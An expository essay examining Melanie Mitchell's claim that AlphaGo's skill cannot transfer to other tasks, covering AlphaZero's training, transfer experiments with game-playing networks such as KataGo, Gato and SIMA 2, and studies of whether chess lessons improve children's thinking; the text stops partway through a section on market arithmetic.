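# Melanie Mitchell's argument that AlphaGo's skill does not transfer to other tasks

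## What Mitchell said about AlphaGo, and why each game needed a new network

AlphaGo is a program built by DeepMind to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote about it in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), a survey of the field for general readers. She did not dispute how well AlphaGo played, but objected that, unlike people, it could do nothing else and had to learn every new game from scratch.

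Mitchell's complaint is about transfer, which is the effect that learning one task has on learning or performing another. Everything a neural network like AlphaGo's has learned is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training from scratch means starting from random weights, so the network uses nothing learned earlier. Zero-shot transfer is any success a trained network has on a new task without further training. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the network on the new task, starting from the old weights. If transfer helps, the network learns faster or performs better in the end than one trained from scratch. Earlier learning can also make the new task harder, which researchers call negative transfer.

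Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between very similar tasks such as checkers and chess, from far transfer, between very different ones such as chess and school mathematics. Nobody has a good way to measure how far apart two tasks are. Edge's *Transfer Learning*, an essay on transfer in machine learning, says that tasks seem to have to be "related" for transfer to work well, but that this relation still lacks a precise definition.

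Mitchell's argument concerns transfer, meaning a skill that helps with a task the system has not practised. Reusing a training method on Go and then on chess is not transfer in this sense, because the chess network starts from random weights and gets nothing from the Go network. Training a single network on both games isn't either, because that network has practised both. Much of the disagreement about AlphaGo comes from people answering Mitchell with examples that are not transfer in this sense.

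### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind built several versions of AlphaGo. According to the lecture notes *AlphaGo*, the version that played Lee Sedol first learned to imitate human players' moves in about 160,000 games from an online Go server, and a separate network estimated who was winning. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games and merged the two networks into one. Mitchell explains this later version in the book's two chapters on games, *Rewards for Robots* and *Game On*, where she calls it simply AlphaGo.

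It learned by self-play, that is, by playing against itself. The cycle runs as follows.

1. The network takes in a board position $s$ and gives two outputs. One is a probability $p(a)$ for each possible move $a$, a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The other is a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.
2. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and steps forward through possible moves and replies. When it reaches a position that the search has not met before, the network evaluates that position, and the program adds the estimate to the running score of every move along the path.
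3. The program then counts how often the search went through each candidate move. These counts, as proportions $\pi(a)$, are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, since they rest on 1,600 looks ahead and the guess rests on none. The program picks its move from them.
4. Play continues until the game ends, which gives a result $z$: +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that next time the first guess $p$ lies closer to the search's proportions $\pi$, and the estimate $v$ lies closer to the actual result $z$.

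The choice of moves inside a simulation follows a formula. At each step the program takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average score of that move so far, $N(a)$ is how many simulations have tried it, $N$ is the total over all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network likes and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the tries add up. So the network steers the search early on, and the search's own results take over. The quantity that training reduces is equally short:

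$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part punishes wrong forecasts of the winner, and the second punishes first guesses that differ from what the search went on to prefer.

A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better targets to learn from. The program began with random moves, and after three days and 4.9 million games it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, a set of course slides on the DeepMind paper of that name, Wollowski (2024) describes the network as learning to predict its own move selections and the winner of games. This also explains why the result is so narrow. Every position and target came from Go, so the training encouraged general ideas about games only where they happened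 to help with Go.

In her chapter *Game On*, Mitchell wrongly says that AlphaGo learned by deep Q-learning, the method DeepMind had earlier used on Atari video games. In deep Q-learning, the network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and it learns by making each estimate agree with a slightly later one. AlphaGo Zero's network instead learned from the search's move proportions and the final results of games, as described above. The version that beat Lee Sedol didn't use deep Q-learning either. After the imitation stage, it improved its move choices by reinforcing those that won games of self-play, and it fitted its winner estimates to the outcomes of such games. The search does keep an average that the papers label $Q$, which may explain the mistake. Mitchell also describes each simulation as continuing with partly random moves until the game ends, but AlphaGo Zero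 stopped much earlier and relied on the network's estimate.

None of this weakens Mitchell's argument about transfer. If anything, the Atari work is a clearer example of her point. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for 49 Atari games, but, as Mitchell correctly reports, the system learned each game from scratch.

### One algorithm, three sets of weights

In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), called the result AlphaZero and described it as a "fully generic algorithm" that needed no knowledge of a game beyond its rules. The final version, published in *Science* a year later, is the better source for the numbers because DeepMind had trained the Go player for much longer by then.

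In that paper Silver and colleagues (2018) trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game. All three ran for 700,000 training steps, but the amount of play and the time differed a good deal:

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Moves the network's output can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4,672 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 11,259 |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | 362 |

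Training took only hours because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about twelve thousand years to play 44 million.

The three instances of AlphaZero had the same cycle of search and training, the same general network design and nearly the same settings. The exceptions were the schedule that sets how fast the weights change and the amount of random exploration, which DeepMind scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The shared method worked very well. In chess, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, and lost six, Scientific American reported. Against Elmo, the leading shogi program, it won 91 percent of its games.

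Each network had its own weights, which started as random numbers and were trained on one game only. The programmers also had to supply the rules of each game, because the search uses them to determine which moves are legal, what position each one leads to, and when the game is over and who has won. The networks' outputs also differed, as the last column of the table shows. The Go network has one output for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing, while the chess network needs outputs for every way a piece might travel from one square to another. A Go network has no output that means "bishop takes knight", so to make it play chess, an engineer would have had to replace at least its first and last layers and then train it further.

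DeepMind's publicity made it easy to miss that each game needed its own trained network. *AlphaZero*, a company post by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), introduced the program as "a single system that taught itself from scratch" to master chess, shogi and Go. That is accurate if "system" means the algorithm, but not if it means one trained network that can play all three games.

### The argument of "Beyond Games"

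Some reporters took it that way. The day after the preprint appeared, the technology site SiliconANGLE ran an article titled *DeepMind’s AlphaGo mastered chess in its spare time* (2017), which said that DeepMind did not want AlphaGo to remain a "one-trick pony". A headline with that wording prompted the passage in Mitchell's tenth chapter, "Beyond Games", that started this dispute.

Mitchell first replies that AlphaGo "can't play anything but Go". This is true. The network that beat Lee Sedol never played chess, and the one that did was a different network trained on 44 million games of its own.

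She then makes a stronger claim, that none of AlphaGo's abilities "can be transferred to any other task". The training runs behind AlphaZero don't establish this. DeepMind deliberately started each network from random weights to show how far a program could get with no prior knowledge, so those runs didn't test whether Go weights would have helped with chess. A test would start a chess network from a trained Go network, train it further, and compare it with one that started from scratch. Without such a test, her claim was a prediction. It was a reasonable one in 2019, given the studies the chapter also draws on, in which small changes to an Atari game's screen badly hurt a trained player, as SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study guide to the book, recounts. But those studies involved different networks playing different games.

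Mitchell was more careful about the size of the board. She thought AlphaGo would probably fail even at Go on a smaller grid unless DeepMind retrained it. This is the easiest part of her argument to check, because only the grid changes.

The other half of Mitchell's argument is that people transfer what they learn automatically, and mostly without noticing. Someone who plays Ping-Pong has a head start at tennis, a checkers player picks up chess more easily, and a person who has learned to turn one doorknob can manage the next, whatever its shape. On this view, transfer is a large part of what learning is for. In *Chapter 10*, a student's worksheet built on sentences from the chapter, Finnegan makes the more general point that what counts in human intelligence is less learning any particular skill than learning to think and then applying that thinking flexibly to whatever comes up.

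Mitchell writes that in this respect "the lowliest kindergartner in the school chess club is smarter than AlphaGo". Even a child who plays badly can use what she learns at the club elsewhere, while AlphaGo plays Go superbly but can't apply what it learned to anything else. Mitchell calls this combination the "ultimate idiot savant", a phrase quoted by SuperSummary.

This step has a gap. Ping-Pong and tennis, checkers and chess, and one doorknob and another are all examples of near transfer. The line about the chess club relies on a more ambitious claim, which many parents and teachers believe, that chess teaches children to think. That would be far transfer. Someone could accept all of Mitchell's examples and still doubt that the kindergartner carries much from the chessboard to the classroom. Whether children do is an empirical question with its own research literature.

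The chapter's examples also don't bring out how much the child has learned before the comparison starts. A five-year-old learning chess has already spent five years seeing, talking, handling objects and taking turns with other people, while AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights. The child may seem better at transfer partly because she has much more earlier learning to draw on. The criticism of AlphaGo still holds, since it had no such learning and no way to use it. But the difference matters for how to fix the problem, because a system with very broad earlier training might behave quite differently from a Go program even if its learning algorithm were no better.

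Mitchell argued that the game-playing systems lacked something fundamental to human intelligence. It could be called abstraction, domain generalization or transfer learning, in the wording that Finnegan gives, and she considered it one of the most important unsolved problems in the field. Transfer learning was one of the most active areas of machine learning, but she thought it had made little progress.

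### What happened to the method

Mitchell granted that DeepMind's methods could be applied to another task if the system was completely retrained, but she doubted that this would be easy. She pointed out that AlphaGo's success depended on people who chose the tree search, designed the network and tuned its settings. Warne (2020) picks out the same point in *Artificial Intelligence*, a programmer's review of the book. Mitchell also argued that most of life isn't like a board game. Her example is a robot that loads a dishwasher. Nobody can describe its situation as neatly as a Go position, or score the result as simply as a win or a loss. The year before the book came out, Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that systems that started from zero could become the best in the world at a game within hours, but that researchers were struggling to apply them to anything else.

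In October 2017, just after AlphaGo Zero appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson were already arguing about how far such a method might reach. They had debated for years whether machine intelligence would come from a few powerful general ideas or from many specialised tools accumulated slowly. In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for the few powerful ideas, because it had a simpler design than its predecessors, learned without human games, and in three days surpassed everything people had worked out about Go over many centuries. Hanson replied in "What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?" that simple, general tools with superhuman performance on particular tasks were nothing new. Computers had long sorted lists and fitted statistical models better than any person could, and such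 tools together had not produced anything like general intelligence.

Mitchell and Yudkowsky were arguing about the method. Neither thought that training a network on Go taught it anything about other subjects, so Yudkowsky could be entirely right about AlphaGo Zero without Mitchell being wrong. Two months later, AlphaZero modestly supported Yudkowsky's view, because the same method worked on chess and shogi with very little change. The support was modest because both games share the features that made the method work on Go: exact rules, a board that both players see in full, and a clear winner.

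A better test was whether the method would work outside games, and there is now a good deal of evidence on this. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis published a retrospective, *From games to biology and beyond*, in March 2026, ten years after the match with Lee Sedol. Hassabis (2026) credits AlphaGo's approach with a part in work on protein structure, algorithm design and mathematics, and calls AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical statements in a formal language, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students.

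Proving a theorem in a formal language does resemble playing Go, since a proof is a sequence of steps much as a game is a sequence of moves. A network suggests promising steps, a search tries them out, and the successful proofs train the network. Proof-checking software takes the place of the rules of Go by deciding whether each step is legal and whether the proof is complete. This check makes mathematics a much better fit for the method than a task like loading a dishwasher. Mitchell's caution about how widely the method applies therefore looks too strong in hindsight, at least for fields where a computer can check the answer.

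But no Go skill carried over. Hassabis describes AlphaProof as a combination of language models with AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms, and every link he draws from AlphaGo to a later system is a technique or a source of inspiration. He also calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized", which is close to what Mitchell wrote about the game players. DeepMind's engineers used code and knowledge from their work on Go when they turned to mathematics, but they didn't reuse AlphaGo's weights. Those weights encode what to do with a grid of black and white stones, and a network built to take that grid as input can't process a line of formal mathematics.

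## Game-playing networks tested on changed boards and new games

To find out whether a network carries anything over to a new game, researchers need a held-out task, which is one they kept out of its training. They can then score transfer in two ways. One is the network's zero-shot score on that task. The other is the training saved, which compares the practice it needs from then on with the practice a network trained from scratch needs:

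$$\text{training saved} = 1 - \frac{\text{games needed after earlier training}}{\text{games needed from scratch}}$$

Both networks have to reach the same standard of play, or the comparison means little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chess network trained from scratch takes 10 million games of self-play to reach master strength, while one that starts with weights from Go takes 6 million. The Go weights save 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent, of the training. If the second network took 13 million games instead, the saving would be 1 − 13/10, or −30 percent. This is negative transfer, where starting with the Go weights takes more training than starting from scratch.

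The two measures can give different results. The network that saved 40 percent might have a zero-shot score of zero if it lost every game of chess before its extra training began. The formula also leaves out the number of games used in the earlier training. Someone who only wants a network that plays chess gains nothing by saving 4 million games of chess if the Go training took 20 million games.

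### The Breakout and Pong tests

Mitchell's favourite evidence on transfer comes from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, she said that DeepMind's program had learned to play at a superhuman level. When another group moved the paddle up two pixels, she said, the program could not play at all, because it "hadn't abstracted the notion of a paddle as an object".

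The experiment comes from *Schema Networks* (2017), by Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious AI. They trained their own players rather than testing DeepMind's superhuman program. They used A3C, a later DeepMind method, and 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, which is less than an hour of play at the original console's 60 frames a second. They then ran these players on altered versions of the game with no further training.

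With the paddle a few pixels higher, the A3C networks averaged 0.6 points when given only the screen image, and 11.1 when also given labels marking the objects on it. The group's own program, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4. With the screen image alone, A3C also scored well below the Schema Network when the group put a wall in the middle of the screen (9.6 points against 35.2) or made the target bricks reappear in random places (6.8 against 21.4).

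These scores are poor, but they don't show how far performance fell, because Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for standard Breakout. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 around the average of 0.6, and that average covers only the best two of five training attempts. So the experiment supports Mitchell's general point about brittle players better than her story of a superhuman player that collapsed. In her lecture slides *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, she still presents the shifted paddle after DeepMind's statement that its Breakout program had found "the optimal strategy", as an example of researchers reading too much into what a machine has learned.

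The Schema Network did well because it learns small rules of cause and effect about objects near one another. These rules apply anywhere on the screen, so they still hold when the paddle moves. The program receives a list of objects and learns the rules from experience, such as what happens to a ball next to a paddle. To choose a move, it works backwards through the rules from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The program achieved zero-shot transfer two years before Mitchell's book. However, it relied on a separate system to pick out the objects, which is a large part of the problem that A3C had to solve from pixels.

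Mitchell's book also mentions a Pong-playing network that did worse when the background colour changed. This is an even smaller change than the paddle shift, since it leaves the layout and the best play the same. A network that takes raw pixels as input isn't built to ignore colour, and it couldn't have learned to do so if the background never varied in training.

### Go on smaller boards

Mitchell doubted that AlphaGo could cope with a smaller board, but another Go program, KataGo, uses a single network to play on every board from 9×9 to 19×19. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Wu first posted the paper in February 2019, months before Mitchell's book came out, and revised it in 2020.

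KataGo's design lets the same network play on boards of different sizes. AlphaZero's network ends in layers that have separate weights for each point on the board, so it works on only one size. KataGo's network consists mostly of small filters that process one patch of the board at a time, typically 3×3 points, using the same weights for every patch, so a bigger board only adds more patches. One of the network's inputs marks which points are on the board.

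Some judgements, such as who is ahead, depend on the whole board. For these, KataGo uses global pooling, which boils each of the network's internal maps of the board down to a few numbers. In most of the network these are the map's average, its maximum, and the average multiplied by

$$\frac{b-14}{10}$$

where $b$ is the width of the board. This factor runs from −0.5 on a 9×9 board to +0.5 on a 19×19 one, so the network can adjust its judgement to the size. The count of numbers stays the same however many points the board has.

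But KataGo trained on all these board sizes. At first 37.5 percent of its training games were on 19×19 boards, rising to half after two days. The rest were on smaller boards, with fewer games at each smaller size. About one game in a hundred was on 9×9, or roughly 40,000 of the run's 4.2 million games.

KataGo therefore shows that a Go network need not be tied to one board size, but it does not show that skill learned on a large board carries over to a smaller one the network was not trained on. Mitchell was right about AlphaGo, whose network could not accept a smaller board without changes. To test the more interesting version of her remark, that the skill itself does not transfer between board sizes, someone would have to train a flexible network on one size only and then test it on another.

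### From one board game to another

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, tested transfer between a range of board games, though not Go. They trained networks by an AlphaZero-like method, using a flexible design like KataGo's. The games came from Ludii, a library that describes hundreds of board games in a common format, which let the group match the inputs and outputs of different games. For instance, they could reuse the weights for the first player's stones in one game for the first player's stones in another. Shogi pieces were harder to match, so the group paired them by name or, failing that, by how similar their rules were.

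Each network trained for 20 hours on its own game. The group then moved it to a second game, where it played against a network trained on that game from the start. A win rate of 50 percent means that the transferred network is as good as its opponent. Both networks used a search of 800 simulations per move, so even one that had learned little about the game did not play at random. The transferred network then trained for another 20 hours on the second game and played again.

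| Trained on | Moved to | Wins before further training | Wins after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 9×9 | 30% | 71% |
| Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 9×9 | 1% | 28% |
| Gomoku, 19×19 | Gomoku, 9×9 | 20% | 56% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
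| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 0% |

In Hex, each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. In Gomoku the aim is five in a row, and in Connect6 it is six. Minishogi is shogi on a 5×5 board.

Networks moved to a smaller board, the case Mitchell had in mind, usually lost to networks trained on that size, but often not in every game. Those moved to a larger board did much better, sometimes winning every game. This is partly because games on large boards take longer to play and compute, so the networks trained there had learned less in their 20 hours. A 100 percent win rate may therefore reflect a weak opponent as much as successful transfer.

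The same doubt applies to the most striking result, the 97 percent win rate for transfer from minishogi to full shogi. A network trained on Hasami shogi, a simple capturing game with only one type of piece, also won 53 percent of its games against the shogi network. Training on Hasami shogi is unlikely to teach a network much about full shogi, so the shogi network had probably barely learned the game.

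Misère Hex reverses the goal of Hex, so the player who completes a chain loses. Skill at completing chains therefore leads to losses, and the network transferred from Hex won no games before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it won 98 percent. Much of what the network had learned about chains was presumably still useful once it had learned to avoid them, and a zero-shot test alone would not have shown this.

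Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal connections, and here the old weights often did lasting harm. The 13×13 network still lost every game of ordinary Hex after 20 hours of further training, a case of severe negative transfer. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for connecting stones may differ too much. They also note that some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in ties, which never happen in Hex, so the network may have learned badly misleading expectations about results.

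Individual figures deserve some caution. The group repeated the fine-tuning between games with networks of equal size. The Diagonal Hex and Hex networks were already the same size, so for them this repeated the same experiment. The win rate from the 7×7 Diagonal Hex board to the 11×11 Hex board was 15 percent the first time and 56 percent the second. The fine-tuned networks also had 40 hours of training in total, while their opponents had 20. This comparison fairly tests whether a head start helps, but it doesn't show that the head start was worth the extra training time.

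The results refute the strongest form of Mitchell's claim, if she meant it to cover AlphaGo's whole method. Networks trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero can transfer skill to another game, but they do so unreliably, mostly between closely related games, and after people have matched up the two games' inputs and outputs. Between different games, most win rates were close to zero without further training on the new game.

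### One network for many video games

Researchers working on video games instead trained a single network on dozens of games at once. They usually report the results as human-normalised scores, on which random play gets 0 percent and a human tester gets 100 percent.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one set of weights on 57 Atari games. The difficulty was that the games hand out points on very different scales, so those with large rewards dominated the training. PopArt keeps a running average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns $G$ in each game, and trains on

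$$\frac{G-\mu}{\sigma}$$

so that every game pulls on the weights with similar force. With the games' original points, the median score rose from 0.3 percent without PopArt to 107 percent with it. With rewards capped, as was common at the time, it rose from 60 to 110 percent.

All 57 games were used in training, so these scores don't measure transfer. A network could reach them by learning 57 separate skills in one set of weights. Hessel and colleagues also trained an agent on 30 levels of a 3D environment. The test set had new versions of two levels, and the other 28 were the same as in training. The agent averaged 73.5 percent on the training levels and 72.8 percent on the test set, but this is weak evidence of transfer, because a ten-point drop on each of the two new versions would lower the average by only 0.7 points.

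Four years later, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) asked in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* whether models can "learn something universal from playing many video games". They trained one network on recordings of another program playing 41 Atari games, both well and badly. The network learned to predict the next action and the score still to come, and when it played, it aimed for scores that were high but plausible. It averaged 126 percent of human level across these games, but networks trained on a single game each did better.

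Lee and colleagues held out five more games, including Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, and fine-tuned the network on them to test transfer. They report that it adapted quickly from very little data. This is evidence of the kind of transfer Mitchell's argument is about, though the network had to be trained on each new game first. The fine-tuning took 100,000 training steps, compared with 10 million for the original training.

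DeepMind's Gato appeared in the same month and was trained on an even broader range of tasks, including controlling a robot. According to *A Generalist Agent* (2022), it beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so on 44 of 51. Gato had practised these games too. If skills carried over freely between its tasks, the broader training should have helped it at Atari, but the Atari-only version did much better. The paper suggests that a larger Gato might improve, since DeepMind had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

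*Kinetix* (2024) reports a cleaner test, in which a general agent trained for 5 billion steps on randomly generated physics tasks. It was then fine-tuned on held-out tasks and compared with agents trained on them from scratch. The fine-tuned agent usually did better. Before fine-tuning, it failed at controlling a hopping figure and a walking one, but it learned to succeed at both, which the agents trained from scratch could not do consistently. On another task, steering around large obstacles, the earlier training slowed its learning.

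### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

By the end of 2025, game-playing systems of this kind could start from a model with broad knowledge of the world. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes a version of the company's Gemini model trained further on ten virtual worlds, seven of them commercial video games. SIMA 2 receives the screen image and instructions in ordinary language, and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Most of its game data came from recordings of people playing.

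The team excluded two games from this training: ASKA, a Viking survival game released in June 2024, and Minecraft. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories tested. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, which had trained on many of the same games but did not contain Gemini, completed tasks in two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and navigate unfamiliar menus. In its paper, the team contrasts SIMA 2 with the brittle game-playing networks Kansky and colleagues had tested.

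SIMA 2's play in Minecraft and ASKA is zero-shot transfer of a kind that would have been hard to imagine from the Atari networks. It is less clear how far the skill transferred. Gemini had been trained on a lot of internet material about Minecraft before SIMA 2 played it. ASKA is a better test because it is recent, but it still shares gathering, crafting, building and fighting with the training games.

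The team also tested SIMA 2 on The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device that none of the training games had. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It worked out how to use the device from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen. AlphaGo and the Atari networks could not have done this because they had never learned to read.

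General knowledge alone was not enough to do well in the games. Without game training, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 builds on succeeded at 3.2 percent of tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0 percent. Game training also weakened some of the model's existing abilities. SIMA 2 scored 15 percent lower than the original model on a mathematics test, 20 percent lower on a science test and 8 percent lower on a coding test. Researchers call this loss forgetting, and it is one reason why adding skills to a network is difficult.

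For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts at a sample of the tasks, they succeeded 19 percent of the time in Minecraft and 32 percent in ASKA. The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a human newcomer, but warned against relying heavily on direct comparisons, because people tended to run out of time while SIMA 2 tended to explore badly. The team could count only first attempts because players learned how the game worked within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 could also improve at ASKA by practising tasks while Gemini scored its attempts, but that took repeated rounds of training.

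## Whether people who learn chess think better at other things

Mitchell wrote that parents send their children to chess club because they believe the game teaches children to reason and plan in general. If they are right, children gain general skills from chess that AlphaGo did not gain from Go. Researchers have tested this belief on thousands of schoolchildren, and the more careful tests have mostly found little or no benefit.

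### Chess lessons in English schools

In the 2013/14 school year, 100 English schools with 4,009 pupils aged nine and ten took part in a trial of chess lessons. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, experienced players taught the 30-hour course, which was meant to replace subjects such as music or PE. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups of pupils to chess or to their usual timetable. They predicted in the trial's registration, *Chess in schools and community*, that chess would raise mathematics scores at the end of the following school year.

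In *Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?*, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2017) found no evidence that teaching children chess affected their attainment in mathematics, reading or science.

Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, gave two reasons to doubt this result. The pupils took no test straight after the lessons, so a short-lived benefit could have faded within the year. The mathematics test may also have been too easy to show an improvement, since about half the pupils scored above 75 percent. Foley worked for Chess in Schools and Communities, the charity that taught the lessons. The charity's *Our impact* page still lists better mathematics results among the programme's benefits.

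Neither objection helps the chess-club argument much. Parents who hope that chess will teach a child to think want a benefit that lasts more than a year, and half the pupils still had plenty of room to improve. The design also favoured chess, because the other pupils got nothing new, and an exciting activity can raise scores just by making children keener on school. The chess pupils still showed no gain.

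### When the control group also gets a new activity

Earlier studies had looked much better for chess. To compare studies that use different tests, researchers convert each result to an effect size, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{gain of the chess group} - \text{gain of the control group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores before the lessons}}$$

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled studies of chess lessons and reported an average effect of 0.34 overall and 0.38 for mathematics. An effect of 0.38 would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 65 percent of the control group in mathematics, which is a lot for roughly one lesson a week.

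But in almost all of these studies, the control group carried on as usual. Only one study had an active control group, where the other children also got a new activity, and the effect in that study was 0.10. A single study can't settle much, so Sala and Gobet looked at music lessons and at training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Many more of the studies on music and working memory had active controls.

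| Training and what the tests measured | Effect with passive controls | Effect with active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, on other mental and school skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working-memory training, on other mental and school skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working-memory training, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Far transfer almost disappeared when the control group also had something new to do, while near transfer, in the last row, hardly changed. Researchers still disagree about music. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyzes data from a later Sala and Gobet study and reports an effect of 0.234, where Sala and Gobet had found none.

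Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on chess again, with stricter rules, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. They dropped 18 of the original 24 studies, mostly because the children had chosen to play chess, had taken no test beforehand, or had only filled in questionnaires. They added three studies, and the average effect across the resulting nine fell to 0.13. In the three of those nine that had active controls, it was 0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25, so a modest benefit is still possible. The analysis used only tests taken straight after the training, so a long delay can't explain the small effect.

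*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) describes the larger of two Italian experiments that made such a comparison. In it, 53 pupils had 25 hours of chess, 82 had 25 hours of checkers, and 98 had only their normal lessons. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 out of 6 on a mathematics test, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83. These differences could easily have arisen by chance.

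The smaller experiment used Go as the other activity, and both games took time away from mathematics and science. The Go class scored lowest, at 1.63, against 2.30 for chess and 2.60 for normal lessons. Each group had only one class, so the result is weak evidence about Go, but it gives little reason to think that learning AlphaGo's game makes children better at mathematics. Gobet told Tes, a magazine for teachers, that schools wanting to improve mathematics should do so by teaching mathematics.

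Sala and Gobet did much of this work, so results from other groups matter. In *Stalemate?* (2025), Choi, Hurtado and colleagues studied 12-year-olds in Catalonia, where schools introduced chess in stages and those still waiting could serve as a comparison. After a year, the chess pupils were better at chess, but they were no more patient and no better at critical thinking or attention. This is the most direct test of what the parents Mitchell describes hope for, because it measured thinking skills and not just school marks.

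*Can Chess Improve Math Skills?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from the United States. Researchers randomly assigned 42 classrooms, in schools with many poor families, to chess lessons or a control group. The 32 chess lessons explicitly taught patterns, geometry and graphing, and the tests covered the same topics. The overall benefit fell just short of statistical significance, though some groups of pupils made clear gains. Even if the benefit is real, it may come from the mathematics in the lessons rather than the chess.

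### Why chess skill mostly stays at the board

Sala and Gobet pooled the studies and found that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of mental ability. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. Understandably, some people conclude that learning chess improves thinking, but people who are already good at such tests may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it. The trials point towards this explanation.

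Chess expertise also seems to be very specific. A strong player recognises tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, which are of no use in algebra. Even within chess, players who specialise in one set of opening moves transfer only part of their skill to others. In this respect a grandmaster is more like AlphaGo than Mitchell's comparison suggests.

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks have in common. This "common elements" theory fits the chess trials, and it also helps explain a case in which learning did transfer between school subjects. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analysed a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools, which researchers had assigned at random. Pupils who had the full three-year programme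 did better in mathematics 14 months after it ended. Better reading accounted for about half of this gain, and the mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems.

So far, transfer in people looks possible. But reading better helps a child with nearly every school task, while little of what a child learns about chess is as widely useful.

### Market sums and school sums

Even skills that look almost identical can fail to transfer. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience.

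Members of the team posed as customers and bought odd quantities of two goods. One might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child would have to add 16 and 21 to get 37 rupees, then give 163 back. At least 95 percent of 201 children in Kolkata got the answer right within two tries in each of three sales, mostly in their heads.

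The same children did much worse on school problems. Only 54 percent could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Only 3 percent solved a similar division problem when they heard it aloud, so reading wasn't the only problem. In Delhi the team also paid some children for correct answers, which made no difference.

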